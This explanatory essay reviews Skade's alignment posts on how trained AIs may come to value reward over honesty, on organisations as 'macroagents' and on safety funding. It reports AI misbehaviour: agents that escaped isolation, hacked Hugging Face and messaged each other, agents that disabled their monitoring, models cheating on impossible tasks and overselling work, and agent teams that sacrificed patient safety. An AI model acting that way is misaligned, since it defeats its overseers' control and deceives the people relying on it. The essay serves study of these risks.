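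In the first numbered post, which followed on 30 December, Skade asks why an AI would want anything. He starts with what a mind must do to solve a problem it has never met. One of his examples is the puzzle of cutting a hole in a sheet of paper and climbing through it. Most people have no habit that supplies the answer, so they think of a way to cut, picture the result, see that the hole is too small and try another way. Skade calls this the thinking loop. One part of the mind proposes plans, another predicts their outcomes, and a third judges whether those outcomes are good. Habits are faster but work in fewer situations. For example, a driver going to the doctor may follow the usual road to work by mistake.

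The loop corresponds to a known design in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by giving it a number, the reward, for how well things have just gone. The actor proposes plans. The model, which here means the AI's internal picture of the world and not the whole AI, predicts the outcomes. It learns by predicting what the system will observe. The critic scores the predicted outcomes and learns by predicting future reward. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, uses a design of this kind. Since the actor learns to propose whatever the critic scores highly, the critic determines what the AI aims for. Skade describes alignment, very roughly, as the problem of getting the critic to give high scores to outcomes people like and low scores to outcomes they don't.

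A critic that learns by predicting reward doesn't necessarily value reward itself. Skade knows that heroin would trigger a lot of reward in his brain, but he isn't drawn to it because the part of his brain that acts as the critic has never experienced it. That part is a crude estimator that doesn't capture everything the rest of his brain knows.

Language models have no separate critic, but Skade thinks their written reasoning already goes through the loop to some extent, and that any very capable AI will contain something like it. He uses the version with separate parts because it is easier to analyse.

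He also argues that as an AI grows more powerful, its preferences will come to cover the whole future of the universe, and that for most such preferences the best future contains no people. He says this is not yet a strong argument for doom, because nobody picks an AI's values at random. The risk depends on which values training will produce.

### Why rewarding honesty may not teach it

*[Advanced Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn?*, posted on 2 January 2026, takes up that question. Skade begins with what he calls the distributional leap. Developers can safely test an AI only while it is too weak to take over the world, so they have to use what the critic has learned to predict how the AI will behave once it is strong enough to do so.

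His example is a chatbot. The actor proposes a reply, the model predicts how the user will respond, and the critic scores the result. The critic can also read the model's internal activity, including signs of whether the model takes a statement to be true. A person grades how harmless, helpful and honest the replies are, and the critic learns to predict the grades.

To value honesty, the critic has to lower its score when a reply conflicts with what the model believes. The model probably detects such conflicts already, because users often react badly to falsehoods, so the critic only has to use that signal. But the model also tracks what the user believes, and the critic can use conflicts with those beliefs about as easily.

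Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a person grades 1,000 answers and rewards 20 false ones that they believe are true. A critic that values honesty wrongly predicts a low grade for all 20, while a critic with a perfect model of the grader makes no errors. Training corrects the critic after every error, so these 20 errors push it away from honesty and towards telling people what they already think. ELK has the same problem with the human simulator.

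This is the first of Skade's four problems, that predicting reward beats being nice. One remedy is scalable oversight, in which AIs help people grade more accurately. This would reduce the 20 mistakes, but Skade doubts it would be enough, because a smarter AI could learn exactly what persuades its graders. He also suggests keeping the AI ignorant of how its training works, or giving it good values early and then freezing the critic before it learns to value reward itself. Keeping the AI ignorant would be hard with his chatbot, because its model has to predict people's reactions.

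The example shows the direction of the pressure but not its strength. With 2 mistakes instead of 20, the critic that models the grader would still score higher, but a critic that started out honest might stay nearly honest for a long time. The example doesn't show whether this would happen, because Skade's critic starts from scratch.

### Simple words and alien concepts

Skade's second problem is that niceness only seems simple to people, though many hope it will win because it is simple. Doing what someone wants, for example, means doing what they would like if they knew all the consequences. That is more complicated than predicting whether they will like a piece of text, and it predicts reward less well.

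He borrows a warning from Yudkowsky about biologists before 1966 who thought foxes would limit their own breeding to protect their food supply. They asked what a sensible person would do and expected evolution to find the same solution. When Michael Wade later bred insects in the laboratory, selecting for small populations, the adults ate eggs and larvae instead of restraining their breeding. Skade thinks people make the same mistake about training when they assume that an AI rewarded for finishing tasks as intended will come to care about the intention.

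Human honesty is also a misleading guide to how an AI would behave. Skade favours a theory that the brain mildly punishes people whenever they imagine someone they like disapproving of them, even if they are nearly certain nobody will find out. This makes most people reluctant to lie when they could get away with it. Nobody yet knows how to give an AI a similar reward.

His third problem is that the AI may not think in human concepts. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which John Wentworth discusses in the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), predicts that many kinds of mind will form roughly the same high-level concepts. An alien looking at Earth, for example, would probably end up with something like "tree". *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* offers the guess that Yudkowsky basically rejects the hypothesis, at least in the places that matter.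 Skade takes a position in between. He agrees that "tree" is a natural concept, but expects love and laughter to be harder for a mind without the brain circuits behind them, and suspects that "kindness" and "helpfulness" are less natural than they seem.

The critic might therefore learn a messy collection of patterns that happen to predict reward. These patterns could favor the nice option among those available in training, but something bizarre once the AI has far more options. Skade guesses that the result could be a universe filled with text-like conversations that faintly resemble people solving problems together. He thinks better methods might instead produce a rough version of the intended values, which could be catastrophic or merely wasteful depending on the details.

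A commenter made an important correction. If the hypothesis is true, it is because the world has structure that any good model of it will reflect. But the critic learns to model reward rather than the world, and reward is a single number that carries much less information than an image. So natural abstractions constrain the model much more than the critic, which gets its concepts from the model but can assign value to almost any combination of them.

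Another commenter replied that single-number scores can convey a lot over a whole course of training if an intelligent judge assigns them, and that developers now train AIs on judgements against written criteria, which can include ethical ones. Skade's replies in the thread deal with a different subject. The objection makes his third problem worse, because an AI could understand kindness perfectly well and still not value it. This reply to the objection helps only as far as the judge is right, so the grader's mistakes remain a problem.

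### Values for a superintelligence

Skade's fourth problem is that even if training succeeds and the critic values helpfulness in the ordinary human sense, this may still fail in a superintelligence. Helpfulness is a property of actions, and it is unclear what it means to rank whole futures of the universe by how helpful they are. The AI's concepts may also change as it learns. It might begin with a simple picture of its overseer with one part labelled "values", and later find that the overseer's mind contains urges, considered wishes and mistaken beliefs about what the overseer wants. It would then have to decide which of these it was supposed to care about.

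Skade's candidate for a goal that would survive this is Yudkowsky's idea of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). In his account, listing everything people value would be hopeless, so the AI should use its understanding of people to work out what they want. It should follow the wishes they endorse on reflection, not their cravings, and it mustn't manipulate them into wanting something easier to provide. People can also be wrong about their own values, as some past defenders of slavery may have been, so the AI should ask what a person would want if they were smarter and had time to think. There are many ways to imagine a smarter version of someone, and the AI should act where those versions agree. The CEV of humanity is what everyone's extrapolated wishes have in common.

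Much of this is still undefined, including how to settle conflicts between people. Skade treats CEV as a placeholder for a target not yet specified. He would prefer the first powerful AIs to be corrigible rather than aimed at CEV, so that they can help people reach a safer position.

One reader said that Yudkowsky had disavowed CEV almost immediately. Another quoted passages in which Yudkowsky says only that CEV is far too difficult for a first attempt, and the first reader withdrew the word "disavowed". The first reader also made the more useful point that companies will probably aim for AI that follows instructions, which is easier to build and sell than AI that looks after humanity's interests forever. Skade replied that he had written the first three problems mainly with helpfulness and instruction-following in mind. Only the fourth is about CEV, and he agreed that nobody should aim for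 CEV now.

### Alignment by default

A much more optimistic case appeared on LessWrong in late 2025, before Skade posted his four problems, so it doesn't answer him directly. On this view, alignment is largely happening already. As companies have applied more reinforcement learning, each generation of language models has become better at doing what its developers intend. The models learned from human writing what good behaviour looks like, and a little further training is enough to make them adopt it. In one test, instructions that strongly discouraged deception brought it close to zero. The models' written reasoning is mostly honest, and nobody has seen them plan a takeover.

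Readers disagreed about how honest AI models are. One had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned document it couldn't read. ChatGPT made some up, then made up more when he insisted on real ones. Others saw this as an ordinary hallucination, since a system that produces plausible text will produce plausible quotations. Another reader cited Anthropic's figures showing that Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible programming tasks 35% of the time even when the prompt asked it to report the problem instead.

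*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), which a researcher at Anthropic adapted from an internal document, accepts that current models are mostly well aligned but argues that developers have met only the easy version of the problem, because people can still read what these models do and see when it is wrong. The researcher worries most about extensive training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, because such tasks reward gathering resources and influence. At the start of 2024 he put the chance of catastrophe from such training at 20 to 25%, and nearly two years later he thought developers had barely begun to encounter this risk.

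Skade's position is closer to the optimists' than his chatbot example suggests. He says that today's language models don't work like the example, and that starting from human reasoning probably does a lot to make them "mostly nice". The optimists' evidence therefore doesn't refute him, though his four problems don't show that a system that starts this way will go wrong. The dispute is over how much reinforcement learning a system can undergo and still keep the benefits of a human-like starting point. Redwood Research found that AIs often oversell their work. This suggests that even systems that begin with human concepts are under pressure to please a grader, but it doesn't show that the pressure will eventually outweigh the effects of their starting point.

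Skade had planned to discuss this question in a later post. He hoped to publish about one a month, but in August 2026 the series' list of contents still ended with the second numbered post. In June 2026 he wrote that he had spent eight months exploring AI governance and public and political advocacy, and was considering what to do next.

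## August and September 2026: how organisations pursue goals and which safety work matters

After the January post on AI values, Skade posted nothing on LessWrong until at least late March. Skade published four posts between 24 August and 5 September 2026, and none had a comment on LessWrong by 23 September. The first summarises the AI2040 alignment roadmap, a plan for a responsible AI company with a short lead over its rivals, and all its ideas come from the roadmap. The next two are about organisations, and the last is about which safety work makes a difference.

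### What a macroagent is

Skade defines a macroagent as an optimisation process with agentic parts. It pushes the world towards some outcome, and some of its parts pursue their own goals. Companies, markets, countries, the scientific community and teams of AIs are all examples.

Skade describes any macroagent by its memory, its mechanisms and its agentic subsystems. A car manufacturer's memory is the information its members share, such as product designs, financial records and customer data. Its mechanisms are the rules for how members deal with each other and the ways the company enforces those rules. They include who reports to whom, how managers hire and fire, and how much money each department gets. Its agentic subsystems are the departments, teams and employees. Skade compares the memory to a database and the mechanisms to code, though both can be informal. For example, a small team's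 memory includes what people said at a meeting.

A company's goal need not be a weighted sum of what its members want. Skade's examples are leaded petrol and the tobacco industry's misinformation, where companies pursued profit with fewer scruples than most of their employees would have had. He doesn't explain how this happens, but his framework suggests that a manager who turns down a profitable but harmful product is personally worse off, and that the company can promote someone who accepts it.

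The same question arises for a team of AIs. If the AIs are misaligned, people might still be able to arrange them to produce good results, at least until the AIs are smart enough to break out together. If they are aligned, the problem looks more like coordinating people. Skade warns against training AIs in an arrangement that works only if they are aligned, because they will probably learn ruthless behaviour if it earns more reward.

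The second post names five "design lenses" for improving a macroagent: incentives, evolution, information and decision routing, knowledge aggregation, and value aggregation. Evolution includes both selection, as when elections favour politicians who are good at winning them, and deliberate redesign. Routing is about who learns what and who decides. Knowledge aggregation combines members' beliefs, as a market price does, while value aggregation combines their wishes, as a vote does.

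Skade says this mostly rearranges ideas from economics. He posted the list with a note to himself to check how complete it is. He also thinks public research on making teams of AIs more capable is probably harmful, because the largest teams will soon be doing AI research inside AI companies. This is awkward for his project, because much good advice on running an organisation would also help those teams.

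### Work that is hard to grade

In Skade's account, incentives fail when the people doing the work don't benefit in proportion to how well it serves its purpose, often because the results are hard to measure. If nobody grades the work, people do it carelessly because they put their effort into tasks that do affect their careers, and AIs may not know how to try hard at something their training never covered. If a manager grades a rough substitute for the real goal, people and AIs learn to score well on the substitute, as students do when they study for the exam instead of the subject.

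Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's multitask model, from economics, offers a partial solution. A programmer might earn a bonus for every finished feature but nothing for security, which the company can't measure. The bonus leads the programmer to spend less time on security. A smaller bonus may serve the company better, because a programmer with less to gain from features may do both jobs out of professional pride. The company can also assign security to someone who doesn't work on features.

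The first remedy relies on professional pride, which an AI may not have. Skade thinks social instincts keep most people from exploiting every flaw in how others judge them, and that a few people, such as Einstein, do very well at work that is hard to measure. He expects AIs to be worse in both respects, which fits his earlier doubts about AI and open-ended research. During training, an AI's most important incentive is its reward, and Skade concedes that thinking about macroagents adds little to the ordinary analysis of rewards.

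Some bad incentives persist even when everybody can see them. For example, employers prefer graduates of a famous university because the best students go there, and the best students go there because employers prefer its graduates. A cheaper rival struggles to attract either group, since nobody gains by switching alone.

### Prediction markets and decisions

A prediction market rewards accurate forecasts. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price approximates the event's probability. A company could run a market on whether a product will succeed if launched, and cancel all bets if it decides not to launch. Skade points out that this price can measure something other than what the company needs to know.

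The numbers in this example are invented. The company's managers receive a private signal about the product, such as a confidential test result, which is equally likely to be good or bad. The product succeeds 80% of the time after a good signal and 30% of the time after a bad one. If the managers launch only after good signals, only bets on products with good signals count, so the market price should be 80%. If they launched regardless of the signal, the product would succeed in 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55% of cases.

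Both figures are correct. The first is p(success | launch), the success rate among products the company chooses to launch. The second is p(success | do(launch)), the success rate if someone forces the launch regardless of the signal. A chief executive who sees the 80% and orders a launch before the signal arrives has only a 55% chance of success. A rival product with a 70% chance regardless of its signals would then be the better choice, even though its market price is lower.

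If traders expect the chief executive to do this, the price changes, so they are predicting how people will react to their own predictions. Skade thinks such prices can be very inaccurate until shortly before the decision, because an option looks better than it is when more information about it is still to come. An experiment with bets on coins showed this effect, though the market still led to the right decision in the end.

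One proposed fix is to count only bets on cases where chance made the decision. If a lottery decided 5% of launches, the price for those cases should be 55%. But the company would cancel the other 95% of bets, so traders would have little reason to do careful research. Skade doesn't know whether anyone can solve this second problem. He thinks working on it may be valuable alignment research, because the same difficulty arises when people reward an AI for predicting the results of possible decisions.

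### One theory for every level

Skade says in a footnote that he doesn't find the search for a "scale-free" theory of agency especially promising, though he isn't sure. Such a theory would represent an employee, a department and a whole company by the same kind of mathematical object. Jan Kulveit argues in *Hierarchical Agency* (2024) that AI alignment badly needs one. He compares the current state of the field to the time before game theory, when generals, gamblers and moralists all knew something about conflict and cooperation but had no common mathematics for it. He wants to be able to describe a company that gains agency at its employees' expense, and eventually what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts.

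A reviewer of Kulveit's post offered a toy model in which a choice counts as intended if some set of beliefs and goals would make it the single best option. Two players each choose heads, tails or a coin flip. If both flip, one player's flip can be intended, for example if that player wants to match the other and believes the other would foresee and counter any definite choice. The pair's joint choice can't be intended, because it gives each of the four outcomes a 25% chance, and whatever values the pair puts on those outcomes, picking the best one is at least as good as an average of all four.

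This fits Skade's view that macroagents usually contain agents without being agents themselves. It also gives Kulveit some support, because it suggests that there can be an exact answer to when a group is an agent. Skade's framework has terms for describing a company but no exact test of whether the company is an agent. Kulveit had listed requirements for a theory but had no theory that met them.

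### Teams of AIs in an experiment

In November 2026, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues) reported an experiment that bears on Skade's framework, though it was not designed to test it. The researchers gave the same job to a single AI agent and to a team of nine, a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

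The agents had to choose between safety and cost because they could not catch 95% of sepsis cases within the $100,000 budget. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, and each treatment cost $4,000. Catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, which would cost at least $108,000.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the two least capable. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So a team can choose a different trade-off than its members would alone, as Skade's account of macroagent goals implies, but the size of the difference is hard to predict.

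On the sepsis task, Srinivasan and colleagues traced most of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, to notice that it harmed patients, and to fix it once they noticed. Across all models, the researchers estimated the single agent's advantage at 24 points, or 4 points after controlling for those three behaviours. The link was weaker for the news task.

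Group chats, reviews of each other's work, and telling every programmer to take responsibility for safety did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change any part of the software, and to have the manager write a safety document for the whole team. In Skade's terms, the document adds to the team's memory and the safety lead changes how decisions are routed. His second post recommends always making one agent clearly responsible.

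But Skade says routing mostly affects efficiency, and he doesn't list it among the lenses for alignment. The experiment suggests it belongs there, because routing responsibility to one agent changed how the team weighed patients against money. Incentives may still have contributed, since developers train agents to follow instructions closely, which could make the agents reluctant to fix a colleague's module. The experiment used only Anthropic's models, so teams built on other companies' models may behave differently.

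### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The break-in happened during internal tests of the models' hacking abilities. Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* that the company called it an "unprecedented cyber incident".

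OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) appeared on 26 August, the same day as Skade's first macroagent post. The agents involved were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They got around both restrictions, left messages for one another, and searched other companies' systems for solutions to their test problems. Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI found that its training had rewarded complicated forms of cheating and that the agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible.

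Skade uses the incident as an example of what can happen when AIs lack human social instincts. The group of agents also fits his definition of a macroagent well, although he doesn't discuss it that way. Nobody had designed the organisation or given it a goal, but the agents used the messages as shared memory and divided the work among themselves. Some stopped pursuing their own tasks to gather access that might be useful to the group.

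OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, moved staff to security and alignment, and extended its monitoring. It already had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but they weren't running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its late-August monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but it had improved that system with hindsight.

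### What companies would fund anyway

These events are the background to *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis*, which Skade posted on 5 September. He argues that people who want to reduce AI risk should ask how companies and governments will adjust to their work, and he describes two equilibria.

The first is commercial. Safety work protects a company's brand and helps it avoid lawsuits and regulation, so the company funds it until another dollar spent on safety earns no more than another dollar spent on making AI more capable. Suppose a company wants 100 units of safety work and a charity supplies 20 of them. The company can cut its own work to 80 and keep the same total. The charity has then only freed some of the company's money, most of which probably goes towards racing faster.

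Skade still thinks it matters that people who care about catastrophic risk do safety work at AI companies, because others may hide problems to make the measurements look good. Some companies may also spend more on safety than their commercial interest requires. He doesn't think ignoring this equilibrium has caused many bad funding decisions so far, since until recently companies had little commercial reason to do work relevant to existential risk.

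The claim that outside work has roughly no effect assumes that companies cut their own work by as much as others add, which is unlikely. *notes on risk compensation* discusses a model in which people respond to added safety by taking more risk, but cautions that a version with only that effect is not realistic for any domain. If the company in the example cut its own work by 10 units instead of 20, half of the charity's contribution would remain. Outside research can also make safety cheaper, for instance through a better monitoring tool, and a company may then buy more of it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* says that AI companies increasingly do safety research themselves. That makes overlap more likely, but it doesn't show how much they would cut back if others did more.

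The Hugging Face incident supports a weaker version of Skade's claim. OpenAI already had monitors that might have caught the problem but wasn't using them on those tests. A stronger reason to use them would probably have helped more than further research on such tools.

### Warning signs and what follows them

The second equilibrium works like a thermostat. Warning signs make companies, governments and the public more aware of risk, which leads to more safety effort. More effort leads to fewer warning signs, so awareness and effort fall again. Effort settles at whatever level seems adequate given the failures people see. That level may be far too low if AIs are only pretending to be well behaved.

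If this is right, safety work that prevents visible failures may achieve little in the long run, because it also removes the reason for further effort. Skade says more warning signs would be great as long as people can still contain the AI, because a very large one might lead to a treaty. He thinks preventing them may be harmful, but only slightly, because small failures can also prompt work that prevents bigger ones. He considers control measures, which restrain an AI even if it is misaligned, essential once AIs could otherwise take over, but less clearly desirable before then. He doesn't know when that point will come and says it could be soon.

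That uncertainty is a serious problem for anyone acting on the model. A failure can serve as a warning only if people survive and notice it. An outside investigator of the Hugging Face incident, writing for Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". If so, a strategy that relies on further warnings would not get them.

OpenAI's costly response in the summer is what the thermostat model predicts, but the record of autumn 2026 is mixed. By 16 October the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). The smaller number of later cases may mean that the extra effort worked, or only that recent cases take time to come out. On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring,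 according to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026).

A failure also has no effect on governments until somebody tells them about it. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not hear of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

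In the United States, warning signs have so far led to bills. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi quotes Democratic congressman Ted Lieu, who presents the AI Kill Switch Act as a response to dangers like the Hugging Face incident. Lieu introduced the bill with a Republican, Nathaniel Moran. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI by 4 December, and none had become law. One would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, while another sets no binding federal safety standards.

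Four and a half months is a short time for legislation, and Skade says the adjustment can be delayed and jerky. But this makes his model hard to test, because almost any delay is consistent with it. The model also doesn't explain why the eventual policy should be good, which he only hopes for. A frightened legislature could pass a weak law and then do nothing more.

For this reason he thinks warning signs make political advocacy more valuable. Someone has to explain an incident to politicians and have a plan ready. He reports that a friend who does this in Germany finds politicians are often rather shocked by the details of the Hugging Face incident. He also finds it plausible that pandemic preparedness would be better today if well-funded groups had already been lobbying for it when Covid-19 hit, though he notes that they would not have faced a strong opposing lobby.

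Skade himself raises the objection that advocacy for AI regulation may also cancel out, because technology companies will probably spend more on lobbying if donors put more money into advocacy. He replies that cancelling it out would at least cost the companies money, probably much more than the advocates spend, because the advocates have the truth on their side and people don't trust technology companies. Extra lobbying also brings diminishing returns. The reply is plausible, but he gives no evidence on what lobbying achieves per dollar, and companies can afford to be inefficient.

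He advises funders to support policy advocacy on existential risk or research on treaty verification, meaning ways to check that countries keep an agreement to limit AI. Verification research fits his argument well, since it hardly affects how many warning signs appear and companies have little commercial reason to pay for it. Both advocacy and verification research would serve his Plan 1 of stopping the race. The organisations he suggests funding include MIRI and ControlAI, which campaigns for binding rules on AI.

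There is some evidence that such advocacy can win support. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, writes that ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 of them supported its campaign on superintelligence and extinction risk. The figures are the group's own. They date from February 2026, so most of those lawmakers signed up without an incident like the one at Hugging Face to persuade them. The figures don't show whether they would vote for a costly law over the companies' opposition, which would be a harder test of their support.
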